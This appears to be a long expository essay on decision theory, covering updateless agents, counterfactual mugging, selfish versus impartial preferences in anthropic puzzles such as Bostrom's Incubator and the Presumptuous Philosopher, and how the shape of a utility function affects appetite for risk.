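The proof for UDT1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once, assumes that the environment is fair, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on the behaviour it produces. For any policy that includes a self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without one. The two therefore have equal expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. UDT1, which chooses one action at a time, needs stronger assumptions, because an agent stuck with a badly coordinated set of actions would have a reason to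 modify itself.

The proof works no matter whose welfare the utility function measures, whether everyone's or only Anna's. It requires the same utility function and the same prior throughout, so it doesn't cover an indexically selfish agent, whose "me" refers to a different person after copying. Reflective consistency therefore gives such an agent a reason to settle on some fixed utility function, but no reason to choose an impartial one.

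The same paper gives two reasons to doubt that an agent should reason from as far back as possible. In a variation on the counterfactual mugging, Omega uses a biased coin and lets you watch some practice tosses first. Omega then asks you for $10 if the coin lands heads, and gives you $100 if it lands tails and you would have paid on heads. If Omega predicts only what you would do after the tosses you actually saw, you should use them to estimate the bias and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If its prediction averages over every sequence you might have seen, the practice tosses make no difference and you should treat the coin as fair. So an updateless agent behaves as if it had updated unless outcomes in other possible situations depend on its not doing so.

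The other reason is that real agents have to think before their beliefs become reliable. Demski and colleagues point out that the earliest beliefs of an agent with limited computing power can be almost anything. A policy that looks best given those beliefs may be arbitrary, and the same seems to be true of the agent's earliest goals.

### Caring slightly less about the other world

Dai also considered an agent that keeps some, but not all, of its concern for worlds its observations rule out. He illustrated this with a version of the counterfactual mugging in which the prize is $101 instead of $10,000 and the price is still $100.

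A fully updateless agent still pays, because the policy is worth 0.5 × $101 − 0.5 × $100 = $0.50. Now suppose that, after seeing tails, the agent gives the heads world a fraction *k* of its original weight. It pays only if

0.5 × *k* × 101 > 0.5 × 100,

so *k* must be greater than 100/101, or about 0.99. An agent that cares 2% less about the other world keeps its money. With the original prize of $10,000, the agent would pay for any *k* above 0.01. The standard case therefore can't distinguish full updatelessness from a very diluted version.

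An agent in between isn't reflectively consistent. If *k* is 0.9, it wants to pay before the toss and refuses afterwards, so beforehand it would pay up to 50 cents to bind itself. But at a price of $100, it changes its mind only when the prize is between $100 and about $111, and refusing then loses it less than $5.56 in expected value. A person might accept that loss to keep values they recognise.

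This kind of discount does little to make an impartial agent cautious. In the earlier gamble with a predictor, the expected benefit in the worlds the agent had ruled out was 10^8 units and the expected loss was 0.99, so the agent would refuse only if *k* were below about one in a hundred million.

Dai also suggested dividing the utility function into two parts. The part that concerns other people would be updateless, and the part that concerns oneself would change with observations. Suppose that each dollar counts for 1 in Anna's self-regarding part if she receives it in a world she hasn't ruled out, and that a dollar going to anyone, in any world, counts for λ in the other part. Once she has seen tails in the standard mugging, the $10,000 she would have received on heads no longer counts in her self-regarding part. She pays if 0.5 × λ × 10,000 exceeds 0.5 × (1 + λ) × 100, which requires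 λ to be above about 0.01. She would then be paying out of benevolence towards people in general, including the Anna who saw heads.

The two parts have to use the same scale. If Anna rescaled the probabilities in her self-regarding part after each observation but left the other part alone, she would become more selfish whenever something unlikely happened to her. An observation with a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 would make her self-interest count a thousand times as much as before. She can avoid this by dropping the worlds her observations rule out, without rescaling the probabilities of the rest.

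### A bargain between selfish and altruistic parts

If a person has a selfish part and an altruistic part, the two might also make a deal. Dai found in 2014 that this deal could reverse the case for large risks. He imagined Tom, who wants to maximise total welfare and hardly discounts the future, and Eve, an egoist who discounts it steeply. Neither knows how much computation, and therefore how much life, the universe could eventually support. They give a probability of one half to a limit of about 10^120 operations and one half to a limit too large to write out.

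Tom agrees to give Eve his $1 million if the universe turns out to be small, and Eve agrees to give Tom $100,000 if it turns out to be large. Eve expects to gain 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $100,000 = $450,000. Tom expects to lose the same amount of money, but he gains overall if a dollar does more than ten times as much good in the large universe as in the small one, and he thinks it would do vastly more.

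Dai then applied the bargain within a single person, using a model in which delegates represent moral theories in an imaginary parliament. *A Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* assigns delegates in proportion to the person's confidence in each theory, and the appropriate choice is the one the parliament would reach. In an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, someone with 10% confidence in total utilitarianism and 90% in egoism might live selfishly but donate part of their income to research on existential risks.

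But the delegates can trade votes across possible universes. Suppose the utilitarians give up all their votes in the small universe for an extra 9% in the large one. They then have 0% of the votes in the small universe and 19% in the large one, while the egoists have 100% and 81%. The egoists gain if they care equally about both universes, because their average share rises from 90% to 90.5%. The utilitarians gain if votes in the large universe are worth more than about 1.11 times as much to them. Dai thought our universe now looks like the small one. Someone whose delegates had made this trade should therefore act as a complete egoist here and turn down a large risk that Bostrom's donor might have taken.

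Dai noticed that he still cared about the long-run future even when he supposed the universe to be small, so either he had no such parliament or its delegates hadn't thought of the deal. He had no specific argument against behaving as if they had, but he found the conclusion strange and had doubts about UDT. Forbidding the trades is also unsatisfactory, because the person could then end up with a plan that every one of their theories ranks below some alternative. Dai later allowed, in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), that a total utilitarian might reject the argument for various reasons.

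One commenter doubted that people could keep their side of the deal. If the universe had turned out to be large, the selfish part would have owed the altruistic part enormous sacrifices, which people may be unable to make without becoming less useful. If they can't make them, the altruistic part has no reason to keep its side either. Another commenter, worried about what they called "the dead hand of her past empirical evidence", proposed that a person should keep only the deals her delegates would have made earlier if they had known what she knows now. Delegates who already knew the size of the universe wouldn't have traded on it. This removes the puzzle, but by updating, so anyone who accepts it needs to explain why Anna can't also update on who she is when someone tells her to forget it.

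Correlations between different people's decisions have the opposite effect, and can make a small degree of altruism matter a great deal. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* considers agents whose decisions are correlated and who have both private goals and a shared one. If one of them moves a dollar from its private goals to the shared goal, so do the rest. Suppose an agent values a dollar spent on the shared goal at only a hundred-thousandth of a dollar spent on itself. If a million agents decide alike, moving one dollar puts a million dollars towards the shared goal, which is worth ten private dollars to the agent. Forethought suggests that the multiplier, a million in this example, could exceed 10^30. An almost entirely selfish agent might then support a costly project for everyone's benefit while knowing exactly who it is, but an agent that gives the shared goal no weight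 would not, however many others' decisions were correlated with its own.

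## What odds a self-interested agent should accept when its existence depends on a coin

A person who knows that she is Anna can imagine not knowing it, but it is harder to say what she would have wanted before she existed. An updateless agent may face this problem because its prior can contain worlds in which it never exists, and its policy has to cover those too. The simplest case of this kind is Nick Bostrom's Incubator. In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a coin and creates one person on heads or two on tails. Each person may pay $*x* for a ticket that pays $1 on tails.

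Someone who gives tails a probability of *p*, and cares only about the money from her own ticket, should pay up to $*p*. Under SIA she would pay 67 cents, and under SSA 50 cents. Bostrom defended the lower figure and Ken Olum defended SIA. Updateless decision theory instead keeps the coin's probability at one half and bases the price on what the agent values.

### Prices under total and average preferences

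Everyone in the Incubator reasons in the same way from the same information, so either they all buy or nobody does. If they care about the total amount of money that people have, the policy of buying is worth

1/2 × (−*x*) + 1/2 × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2,

so they should buy at any price below 2/3 of a dollar. If they care about the average, the two winning tickets on tails count as one, and buying is worth

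1/2 × (−*x*) + 1/2 × (1 − *x*) = 1/2 − *x*,

so they should pay no more than half a dollar. At 60 cents, buying is worth 10 cents to the first group and costs the second group 10 cents. Both groups think that heads and tails are equally likely. They bet as if they disagreed because one of them counts the second ticket.

The break-even price for an agent who cares about the average also depends on who else exists. If the agent averages over everybody, including *n* bystanders who never see a ticket, then a gain of 2(1 − *x*) on tails is spread over *n* + 2 people, and a loss of *x* on heads is spread over *n* + 1. The break-even price is 2(*n* + 1)/(3*n* + 4), which is 50 cents with no bystanders, about 57 cents with one and over 66 cents with a hundred. With a large enough population, the agent bets almost exactly like one who cares about the total. In *Anthropic Decision Theory IV*, Armstrong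 (2011) compared this with a known weakness of SSA, whose probabilities change with the group of observers you count yourself among.

The usual ways of finding the updateless answer fail for self-interested people. You can't ask what they would have promised before the toss, because they didn't exist then. *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* suggests imagining a kindly creator who decides, before the toss, what price to build into the people it may create. If they all want the same thing, the creator can adopt that goal, and it arrives at the two prices above. But if each person wants money for herself, the creator has no single goal to adopt.

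### Armstrong's argument for one half

Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory uses the ordinary probabilities of the worlds, the agents' values and the links between their decisions, but no probability of being in one world or another. Armstrong had noticed that people who disagree about the probabilities can still act alike. Someone who gives tails a probability of 2/3 and counts only her own ticket will pay up to 67 cents, and so will someone who gives tails 1/2 but holds herself responsible for both tickets. He thought there was little point in arguing over whose probability is right if their behaviour never differs.

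When copies share a goal, he could work out their decision by asking what an earlier self would want them all to do. Selfish copies have different goals, so he needed another principle, which he called the axiom of isomorphic decisions. It applies when two situations have the same possible worlds and probabilities, and the same number of agents in each world facing the same choices. The agents' decisions must also be linked in the same way, and each possible set of linked decisions must give the agents the same utilities in both situations. If all the agents know this, the axiom requires them to make the same decision in both.

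Armstrong then compared selfish people in the Incubator with people who care about the average. A selfish person who buys on heads loses *x*. On tails she gains 1 − *x* and doesn't care what happens in the other cell. Someone who cares about the average also loses *x* on heads, and on tails the average of the two people's gains is again 1 − *x*. The gains and losses match, so by the axiom selfish people should pay no more than 50 cents.

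Manfred, a commenter, tested the comparison on a game that doesn't affect who exists. A coordinator tosses a coin and picks deciders at random from ten people, one on heads and nine on tails. The deciders know that they have been picked but not how the coin fell. Each decider gets $700 for answering "nay". Answering "yea" pays $100 on heads and $1,000 on tails. For a selfish player, the policy of answering "yea" is worth

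0.5 × 0.1 × $100 + 0.5 × 0.9 × $1,000 = $455,

while "nay" is worth $350. Armstrong pointed out that the average over all ten players gives exactly the same figures, since 0.5 × ($100 + 9 × $1,000)/10 is also $455. So the axiom gives the right answer here. If a single payment went to charity, no matter how many deciders there were, "yea" would be worth $550 and "nay" $700, and the players should all answer "nay".

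But the match depends on averaging over all ten players. Averaging over the deciders alone would give the charity's figures, and a selfish player who used them would answer "nay", costing her $105 in expectation. The Incubator has no equivalent of the players who weren't picked, because the person missing on heads doesn't exist.

### A gnome in each cell

Beluga's reply in *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* supplies the missing observer by placing a gnome in each of two cells before the machine tosses the coin. On heads, only one cell gets a person, and neither gnome knows which cell is its own. A gnome that sees a person appear takes on that person's goals and advises her whether to buy.

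A gnome's existence doesn't depend on the coin, so it can use ordinary probability. It is certain to see a person on tails and has an even chance of seeing one on heads, so once it sees someone, it gives tails a probability of 2/3. For a gnome that will serve a selfish person, the policy of advising her to buy is worth 1/2 − 3*x*/4 before the toss. Buying was worth the same to Jack, whose calculation had the heads world where only Roger exists in place of the empty cell. The break-even price is therefore again 67 cents. Beluga saw no reason for a selfish person to ignore advice from a gnome that shares her goals and knowledge.

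Updating makes no difference in this calculation. After seeing a person, the gnome values buying at 1/3 × (−*x*) + 2/3 × (1 − *x*) = 2/3 − *x*, which gives the same price as before. Updating doesn't change the selfish player's choice in the game with ten people either. Once she knows that she is a decider, she gives tails a probability of 0.9, so "yea" is worth $910 against $700 for "nay", the same ratio as $455 to $350. So the disagreement about selfish agents in the Incubator is about whether being created is like being picked, not whether they should update.

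### Why the gnome misleads total utilitarians

The gnome seems less trustworthy when it advises someone who cares about the total. It gives tails a probability of 2/3, notices that on tails both people will follow the same advice, and values buying at

1/3 × (−*x*) + 2/3 × 2(1 − *x*) = 4/3 − 5*x*/3.

The gnome therefore recommends paying up to 80 cents for a ticket, although the policy of buying is only worthwhile up to 67 cents. At 75 cents, it recommends buying even though the policy loses 12.5 cents in expectation.

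Beluga had included this result as a puzzle and traced it to counting the second person on tails twice, once in the probability and once in the winnings. People can make a similar error when everyone already exists. Suppose a thousand total utilitarians wait in separate rooms, and a coin decides whether one or two of them, picked at random, can buy the ticket. Those who get the offer can correctly give tails a probability of 2/3. If they also double the winnings on tails, they will pay up to 80 cents, which would be the right policy price if tails led to four purchases. Tails leads to only two, so the right price is 67 cents.

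But the 80-cent calculation is right for some agents, as a commenter showed by splitting any utility function F into two parts. IF equals F in worlds where you exist and 0 in worlds where you don't. JF does the opposite, so IF + JF = F. If F is "my money", IF is the same function, because you have no money in worlds where you don't exist. If F is "everybody's money", IF becomes "everybody's money, but only if I exist". This differs from the preference of an ordinary total utilitarian, who also cares if a stranger loses money in a world where she herself doesn't exist.

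The following table shows the utility of buying for each kind of agent. The two heads cases each have probability 1/4, and tails has probability 1/2.

| Preference | Heads, you exist | Heads, only the other exists | Tails | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | −*x* | −*x* | 2 − 2*x* | 67 cents |
| Total, only if you exist | −*x* | 0 | 2 − 2*x* | 80 cents |
| Average | −*x* | −*x* | 1 − *x* | 50 cents |
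| Average, only if you exist | −*x* | 0 | 1 − *x* | 67 cents |
| Selfish | −*x* | 0 | 1 − *x* | 67 cents |

A gnome that adopts a goal only when it sees a person has the second kind of preference, and for that gnome 80 cents is correct. A total utilitarian shouldn't follow its advice, because the gnome in an empty cell doesn't care about the ticket, while the total utilitarian counts the ticket as a loss. The commenter proposed instead a gnome that adopts in advance the goals a person in its cell would have. This gnome recommends 67 cents, which is correct for total utilitarians. For selfish people the two gnomes are identical, because a selfish person who doesn't exist has nothing at stake.

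This repairs Beluga's argument but also exposes a gap, because even the improved gnome needs to know how much a person values worlds in which she doesn't exist. The commenter set that value at zero, which is harmless here because nobody's decision affects who exists.

### Armstrong's answers

In the same thread, Armstrong defended 50 cents by treating a selfish person as midway between a total utilitarian, who adds the other person's winnings to her own, and someone who hates the other person and subtracts them. For the hater, the two gains on tails cancel out and the ticket loses money on heads, so buying is worth −*x*/2. Averaging that with the total utilitarian's 1 − 3*x*/2 gives 1/2 − *x*, which is zero at a price of 50 cents.

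Beluga replied that the mixture gives 50 cents only if hatred and total utilitarianism are defined in incompatible ways. If the hater cares only about worlds she is in, buying is worth −*x*/4 to her. The matching utilitarian cares about the total only if she exists, so buying is worth 1 − 5*x*/4 to her. Their average is 1/2 − 3*x*/4. Alternatively, the hater might subtract the other person's money in every world. She would then be pleased when a stranger loses *x* in a heads world without her, so buying would be worth 0 to her overall. Averaging that with the ordinary total utilitarian's value gives 1/2 − 3*x*/4 again. Armstrong's figure of −*x*/2 requires the hater to count the loss on heads as her own whoever exists, which is the point in dispute.

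Armstrong also tried changing the gnomes. If gnomes exist only in occupied cells, the price returns to 50 cents. If the gnome in the empty cell instead hates the person in the other cell, it gains *x* when she loses *x*. The two heads cases then cancel, and buying looks good at any price up to $1. But Armstrong had changed only a gnome that never advises anyone. He thought that if changing its attitude could move the price from 67 cents to $1, the original price might be an artefact too.

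These examples led Beluga to refine the condition for trusting a gnome. The gnome must share your goals if you exist and be indifferent among all outcomes in which you don't. The hateful gnome fails the second requirement. A gnome created along with its person has no advantage over her, because it faces the same puzzle about its own existence.

Armstrong next had each gnome care about whichever person was closest. On heads, both gnomes would then care about the same buyer, and the price would be 50 cents. The commenter objected that this gnome, unlike a selfish person, cares about a world where somebody else wakes up next door. Armstrong also tried having each gnome always care about the money of one particular person, who might turn out to have no part in the experiment. This gave a price of 67 cents, which he admitted seemed to support Beluga.

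He still suspected that adding gnomes changed the problem. He imagined an Incubator that always creates two people but, on heads, cancels any deal the second one makes. For people who care about the average, the expected value of buying would then be 1/2 × (−*x*/2) + 1/2 × (1 − *x*) = 1/2 − 3*x*/4, so the most they would pay would rise from 50 to 67 cents. Beluga answered that this was to be expected, since an extra person, unlike an extra gnome, changes the population they average over.

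Armstrong finally restated the disagreement without the gnomes. He had compared selfish and average preferences only by what people receive in worlds where they exist. Swapping one set of preferences for the other doesn't change the values in those worlds, but it does change the value a person assigns to worlds where she doesn't exist, and an updateless agent has to include those. The commenter agreed with this summary.

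### Wei Dai's objections to the axiom

Some of the trouble had appeared three years earlier, when Dai asked what Armstrong's selfish agent should do if she is told that she is in Room 1 and offered a ticket that pays $1 on *heads*. Room 1 is occupied whether the coin lands heads or tails. Armstrong calculated that before she knows her room, a plan to pay *x* for the ticket in Room 1 is worth 1/2 × (1 − *x*) + 1/2 × (−*x*/2) to her, because on tails she has an even chance of being in the other room and paying nothing. She therefore plans to pay up to 67 cents. Once she learns that she is in Room 1, she is certain to bear any loss on tails, so she will pay only up to 50 cents.

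An agent like this can be led into a sure loss. Suppose she agrees to buy the new ticket for 60 cents if she turns out to be in Room 1. When she learns that she is, the ticket is worth 50 cents to her, so she will sell it back for 55, losing 5 cents whichever way the coin fell. Armstrong acknowledged the problem and attributed it to selfishness, since learning her room changes what the agent wants as well as what she believes. He thought she could avoid it by committing in advance or following UDT. An agent who pays 67 cents for the original ticket doesn't have this problem. She thinks the coin landing heads with her in Room 1 is as likely as it landing tails with her in Room 1, so she prices the new ticket at 50 cents both before and after she learns her room.

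Dai's other example uses 100 people taken off the street, so no one is copied or created. We toss a coin, tell 99 of them truthfully how it landed, and tell the remaining one the opposite. You are one of the hundred, and you hear "heads". How much should you pay for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads?

The obvious answer is up to 99 cents. Armstrong agreed, and derived it by averaging over all 100 people. If everyone who hears "heads" buys, then on heads 99 people gain 1 − *x*, and on tails one person loses *x*. Buying is worth

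1/2 × (1/100) × [99(1 − *x*) − *x*],

which is positive below 99 cents.

Dai thought Armstrong's use of that average was unjustified. When someone in the Incubator knows she is in Room 1, the axiom yields a price of 50 cents only if the average excludes the person in Room 2, who can't be her. By the same rule, the average in the street case should include only those who heard "heads". Their average is 1 − *x* on heads, since all 99 get the same, and −*x* on tails. The price is then 50 cents, as if hearing "heads" were no evidence.

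Dai observed that such an agent changes its betting odds only when an observation rules out its being in some possible world. In an infinite universe where everything that can happen does happen somewhere, no observation would do that, so the agent would never change its odds. He took this, together with the agent's inconsistency, as a sign that the axiom was the wrong way to handle selfish preferences.

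Armstrong's second answer was that if we restrict the average to people who heard "heads", we have to correct for how much more likely they were to hear it if the coin did land heads. That brings the price back to 99 cents. But the same correction could raise his price in the Incubator. Suppose the two people the machine could create are as definite as the hundred on the street, so that each has a 1/2 chance of existing on heads and is certain to exist on tails. If the agent has to correct for that difference too, she will pay 67 cents. To keep the price at 50, Armstrong needs a reason to treat being created differently from hearing a word.

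Manfred gave another argument against the axiom by dividing the Incubator's people among more worlds. Suppose the machine tosses two coins. If the first lands heads, it creates one person or nobody, depending on the second. If the first lands tails, it creates one person either way. An agent who cares about the average now values buying at 1/4 × (−*x*) + 1/2 × (1 − *x*), and will pay up to 67 cents. A selfish agent following the axiom has to do the same, even though the only change is that the two people on tails now live in separate worlds, and she never cared about the other one.

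Armstrong responded by restricting the axiom to comparisons between situations with the same worlds and the same number of people in each world. This avoids a contradiction because the axiom no longer connects the one-coin and two-coin versions. But the restriction doesn't explain why a person with no interest in her neighbour should pay 17 cents more when the neighbour moves to another possible world.

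### What each side has to give up

A selfish person who insists on 50 cents can't be completely indifferent to worlds without her. She must count the one person who exists on heads as herself, whoever that is. Beluga, arguing against their own conclusion, tried to justify the lower price without this step. They imagined an egoist who would pay in the counterfactual mugging because the person who wins on heads and the person who pays on tails share a past self. Two people the Incubator might have created don't share one. The egoist therefore feels no more connection to whoever might have been in her cell than to whoever is in the next one, and she bets like someone who cares about the average.

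But a lack of connection doesn't imply that she should average. The commenter pointed out that the egoist still doesn't know how the coin fell and has to decide how much weight to give each person she might be. Her price is 67 cents if she adds their outcomes and 50 if she averages them, but the averager will change her price when she learns her cell, just as she did when she learned her name. If anything, an egoist with no attachment to a possible replacement has a reason to count that person's losses as zero, which also gives 67 cents.

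A selfish person who pays 67 cents has to reject the axiom as Armstrong first applied it, because she doesn't accept that people's decisions should depend only on what they receive when they exist. She must also distinguish a heads world that contains her from one that contains an exact duplicate in her place, even if "Jack" and "Roger" are only labels.

She doesn't need to assume that exactly two people were possible. Suppose the machine picks from a list of *m* possible people, including her. Her chance of existing is 1/*m* on heads and 2/*m* on tails, so buying is worth 1/2 × (1/*m*) × (−*x*) + 1/2 × (2/*m*) × (1 − *x*). The size of the list cancels out, so the break-even price is 67 cents for any list of two or more. She does need to assume that the list is the same on heads and tails.

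In the 2017 version of his theory, Armstrong accepted that selfishness alone doesn't determine the price an agent should pay. He had described two selfish agents in 2014, and he now called the one that pays up to 67 cents "physically selfish" and the one that pays no more than 50 cents "psychologically selfish". He kept a version of the axiom under a new name, but he now applied it to both agents after specifying how each scores every world. Those scores largely determine the price, so the axiom adds little. He therefore gave up the claim that selfish agents in general should pay 50 cents, but still defended that price for one kind of selfish agent. He also said that selfishness isn't a stable concept, because agents able to change their definition of it would have a motive to do so.

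Giving the psychologically selfish agent a fixed utility function removes the loss in Dai's Room 1 case but creates another problem. Such an agent plans to pay up to 67 cents for the ticket on heads and keeps to the plan after learning her room. Suppose the machine always fills Room 1 first, then tosses the coin to decide whether to fill Room 2. The agent in Room 1 would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, even though the coin is fair and nobody has tossed it yet. *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* mentions a related problem, which Bostrom himself pointed out, where SSA odds seem to give people power over chance events they can't influence.

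*UDT can learn anthropic probabilities* proposes giving a selfish updateless agent a prior over the two kinds of selfishness and letting it learn. The agent plays a game repeatedly, remembers the earlier rounds, and weights each copy's welfare by the average of its SSA and SIA weights. Copies whose memories are more likely under SSA then bet as SSA recommends, and the others follow SIA.

A simple game shows how this could work. In each round a coin is tossed, and tails doubles the number of copies of the agent. Every copy remembers all the results. After 100 rounds, a copy that remembers 50 tails has about 360 times as much weight under SSA as under SIA, so it will bet almost entirely by SSA odds. A copy that remembers 67 tails has about 360 times as much weight under SIA as under SSA, so it will bet almost entirely by SIA odds. The agent doesn't have to choose a kind of selfishness in advance.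 But both sets of memories occur in some possible world whichever weighting the agent started with, so its experience can't show that either weighting is the correct way to be selfish.

### Betting on a large world

A difference of 17 cents is small, but it grows with the number of people. Bostrom's best-known example against SIA, the Presumptuous Philosopher, uses far larger numbers. Physicists have narrowed the possibilities to two theories that their evidence supports equally. On one theory the universe contains a trillion observers, and on the other a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are about to run an experiment to find out which is true when a philosopher tells them not to bother. The second universe has 10^24 times as many observers, so she is already willing to bet at odds of 10^24 to one that they live in it. If the experiment then favoured the smaller universe by a million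 to one, she would still favour the larger one by 10^18 to one.

To turn this into a decision, suppose the small universe contains one such philosopher and the large one contains *N* = 10^24, all of whom reason alike. Each can pay $*x* for a ticket that pays $1 if the universe is large. If they care about the total, buying is worth

1/2 × (−*x*) + 1/2 × *N*(1 − *x*),

so they should pay up to *N*/(*N* + 1) of a dollar, which is less than $1 by an invisible margin. Armstrong thought this was no stranger than any other case of maximising expected utility when one outcome has enormous stakes. If the universe is large, there really are 10^24 winning tickets.

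A physically selfish philosopher will pay the same price for a different reason. She collects on only one ticket, however large the universe is. But if there are *N* possible philosophers and the small universe contains only one of them, she has a chance of 1/*N* of existing there. Buying is worth

1/2 × (1/*N*) × (−*x*) + 1/2 × (1 − *x*),

which again breaks even at *N*/(*N* + 1). From the prior, the loss in the small universe is almost certain to be somebody else's. A psychologically selfish philosopher counts that loss as her own whoever suffers it, so she values buying at 1/2 − *x* and bets at even odds.

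In a 2017 discussion of this case, Armstrong says that a selfish philosopher bets at even odds, but he doesn't separate the two kinds of selfish agent, and only one of them bets this way. Beluga accepted that selfish agents should make the extreme bet and didn't think this was a strong argument against SIA-like odds, but didn't explain why in the post. Anyone who finds the bet absurd has some reason to reject the physically selfish utility function, or at least the assumption that a single list of possible people covers both universes.

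These odds weaken the link between self-interest and caution. Suppose the agent gives a prior probability of one in a million to a large world with a billion people in her position, and the rest to a small world with only one. A project would make everyone in her position 1 unit worse off if the world is small and *b* units better off if it is large. With SSA-like odds, she joins only if *b* is at least about a million. With SIA-like odds, she divides the expected loss in the small world by a billion, so she joins even if *b* is only about a thousandth. She can therefore be entirely selfish and still back a project that, by the prior, has only a one-in-a-million chance of helping anyone.

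The agent has to receive the benefit herself, though. The gamble that a self-interested agent refused earlier offered a 1% chance of 10^10 units for everyone together, but only 50 for the agent. SIA-like odds don't change her answer, because the same number of people are in her position whether the gamble succeeds or fails. A larger population doesn't by itself change the odds either. If each of the two universes contained exactly one philosopher, a selfish philosopher would be 10^24 times as likely to exist in the large one, but 10^24 times less likely to be the philosopher if she did. These factors cancel, so she should bet at even odds. If the project itself changed her chance of existing, the result would also depend on the value she puts on not existing.

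## How the shape of the utility function changes the appetite for risk

In most of the gambles so far, every unit of welfare has been equally valuable. But two agents that count the same people can still disagree about a gamble if extra units matter less to one than to the other.

### Linear, concave and bounded utility

Utility is linear if every extra unit adds the same amount. It is concave if each extra unit adds less than the one before, but it can still grow without limit, as the square root does. It is bounded if it never passes some ceiling. The function *x*/(*x* + 100), for example, is 0.5 at 100 units, about 0.91 at 1,000 units, and always less than 1.

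Suppose an agent has 100 units and can give up one for a chance at a prize. The table shows how large the prize must be for the agent to accept.

| Chance of winning | Linear | Square root | *x*/(*x* + 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | about 125 | about 200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | about 3,500 | no prize is enough |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | about 2.5 × 10^15 | no prize is enough |

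With the square root, the agent demands much larger prizes for unlikely wins, but a big enough prize always makes up for a small probability. With the bounded function, giving up one unit lowers the agent's utility by about 0.0025, and no prize can raise it by much more than 0.5, so the agent refuses any bet with less than about a 1 in 200 chance of winning, however large the prize.

People often think a bounded or sharply concave utility function suits a person's own life better than it suits the welfare of strangers. Most of us would take a billion dollars over an even chance of two billion, and the obvious explanation is that the first billion already buys nearly everything we want. (Some decision theorists reply that a utility function only represents which gambles someone accepts, not how much they would enjoy the second billion.) Saving strangers seems different, because the second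 person you pull out of a river has as much to lose as the first.

A life is also not obviously worth the sum of its years. Suppose you were offered the chance to relive one very good year, with your memory of it erased each time, for as long as you would otherwise have lived. If you added up the years, you should accept whenever that year is better than your average one. Hardly anyone would, which suggests that extra years are worth less to us when they bring nothing new.

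### Self-interest and very long lives

Suppose you have 40 years left and could trade them for a gamble in which you either live 10,000 years or die immediately. If the value of your life rises in proportion to its length, you should accept any chance of winning above 0.4%. If it rises with the square root of its length, you need a chance above about 6%. With the bounded function *x*/(*x* + 40), you need slightly more than 50%. An entirely selfish person may accept a very high risk of death or refuse a fairly low one, depending on how much they value the later centuries.

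Commenters disagreed about gambles like this under KatjaGrace's *Winning the power to lose* (2025). The post argued that the stakes in developing AI put most people on the same side, because everyone benefits from a great future and from staying alive. Adam Kaufman replied that people who agree about the odds can still want different things. Some would happily accept an even chance of death or a good outcome from superintelligent AI, while others wouldn't accept a 10% chance of extinction for a 90% chance of utopia.

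Another commenter, Logan Riggs, pointed out that people still risk dying if they don't gamble. About 1% of people die each year, so for those now alive, a year's delay is worth it only if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. Someone certain to die within the year has almost nothing to lose by gambling. The shape of the utility function hardly affects when to gamble, because delay and catastrophe both reduce the chance of reaching the same good outcome, however valuable it is.

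The shape of the utility function does matter to someone who can refuse the gamble altogether. Yair Halberstadt asked Riggs about a switch with a 90% chance of killing everyone and a 10% chance of making everyone immortal, assuming no other route to immortality. Riggs's gut reaction was "nope!" Yet anyone with 40 years left who values years linearly should press the switch, because a 10% chance of more than 400 years is worth more to them than 40 certain years. Riggs may not value years linearly, or he may have been thinking of the other people the switch could also kill.

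A similar problem affects David Patterson's example, in which someone injects a friend's six-year-old daughter with a drug that has a 10% chance of killing her and a 50% chance of extending her life to 200 years. If she would otherwise live to 80, the drug raises her expected lifespan to about 133. Patterson said the girl's mother would still be very upset. But the mother could be upset because nobody asked her or her daughter, so her reaction isn't good evidence that extra years have little value.

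### Gambles shared by linked instances

Impartial and self-interested agents can also respond differently to the same gamble when many instances face it at once. Suppose 10,000 instances of one decision procedure live in the same world, and each holds 100 units. Each can trade them for an even chance of 250 units or nothing. Their decisions are linked, but each instance tosses its own coin.

An impartial agent whose utility is the square root of the total accepts the gamble. If the instances keep what they have, the total is 1,000,000 and its utility is 1,000. If they gamble, the average total is 1,250,000. Individual wins and losses mostly cancel out, so the standard deviation of the total is only 12,500, or 1% of the average. The expected utility of gambling is therefore about 1,118.

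A self-interested agent whose utility is the square root of its own holding has an expected utility of √100 = 10 if it refuses and 0.5 × √250, or about 7.9, if it gambles. It refuses because the other instances' winnings don't reduce its own 50% chance of ending up with nothing.

The difference disappears if a single coin decides the outcome for everyone. The total is then either 2,500,000 or 0, so gambling has an expected utility of 0.5 × √2,500,000, or about 791. This is less than 1,000, so the impartial agent refuses, as does the self-interested agent, whose figures don't change. A little independence restores the difference. If the instances form two equal groups with a coin for each, the impartial agent's expected utility from gambling is about 954, so it still refuses. With three groups it is about 1,024, so the agent gambles.

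A gamble on the long-run future of a civilisation is closer to the single-coin case, since one event may decide how nearly everyone's life goes. Pooling can't make an impartial agent with concave utility more willing to take that kind of risk. Pooling also doesn't help if each of the 10,000 instances lives in a different possible world, because the agent scores each world separately and a win in one doesn't make up for a loss in another. With one instance per world, the impartial agent gets the same figures as the self-interested one, 7.9 against 10.

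It also matters where the impartial agent applies the square root. If it takes the square root of each instance's holding and then adds up the results, gambling is worth about 79,000 and refusing is worth 100,000, so it refuses, as each instance would if choosing for itself. If it takes the square root of the total instead, it makes all 10,000 instances take the gamble, even though each would refuse it.

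Self-interested instances can gain from pooling if they can share their winnings. If they all gamble and then divide the total equally, each ends up with about 125 units and a utility of about 11.2, so all of them should accept the gamble. Once the coins have landed, each winner would rather keep its 250 units, so agents that update would need an enforceable contract, much like insurance, but updateless agents wouldn't. Unlike money, extra years of life are hard to share this way.

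An almost certain profit doesn't always justify a long series of bets. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, the economist Paul Samuelson discussed a colleague who would refuse an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100 but would accept a hundred such bets. Samuelson answered that a virtual certainty of gain is not a complete certainty, and that the improbable loss would be very great, since losing all hundred bets would cost $10,000. The instances are better placed because each brings its own 100 units, so their total holdings grow with the total at risk. But if the impartial agent's utility were the logarithm of the total, it would refuse even with independent coins, because there is a one in 2^10,000 chance that everyone loses, which would leave a total of zero and a utility of negative infinity.

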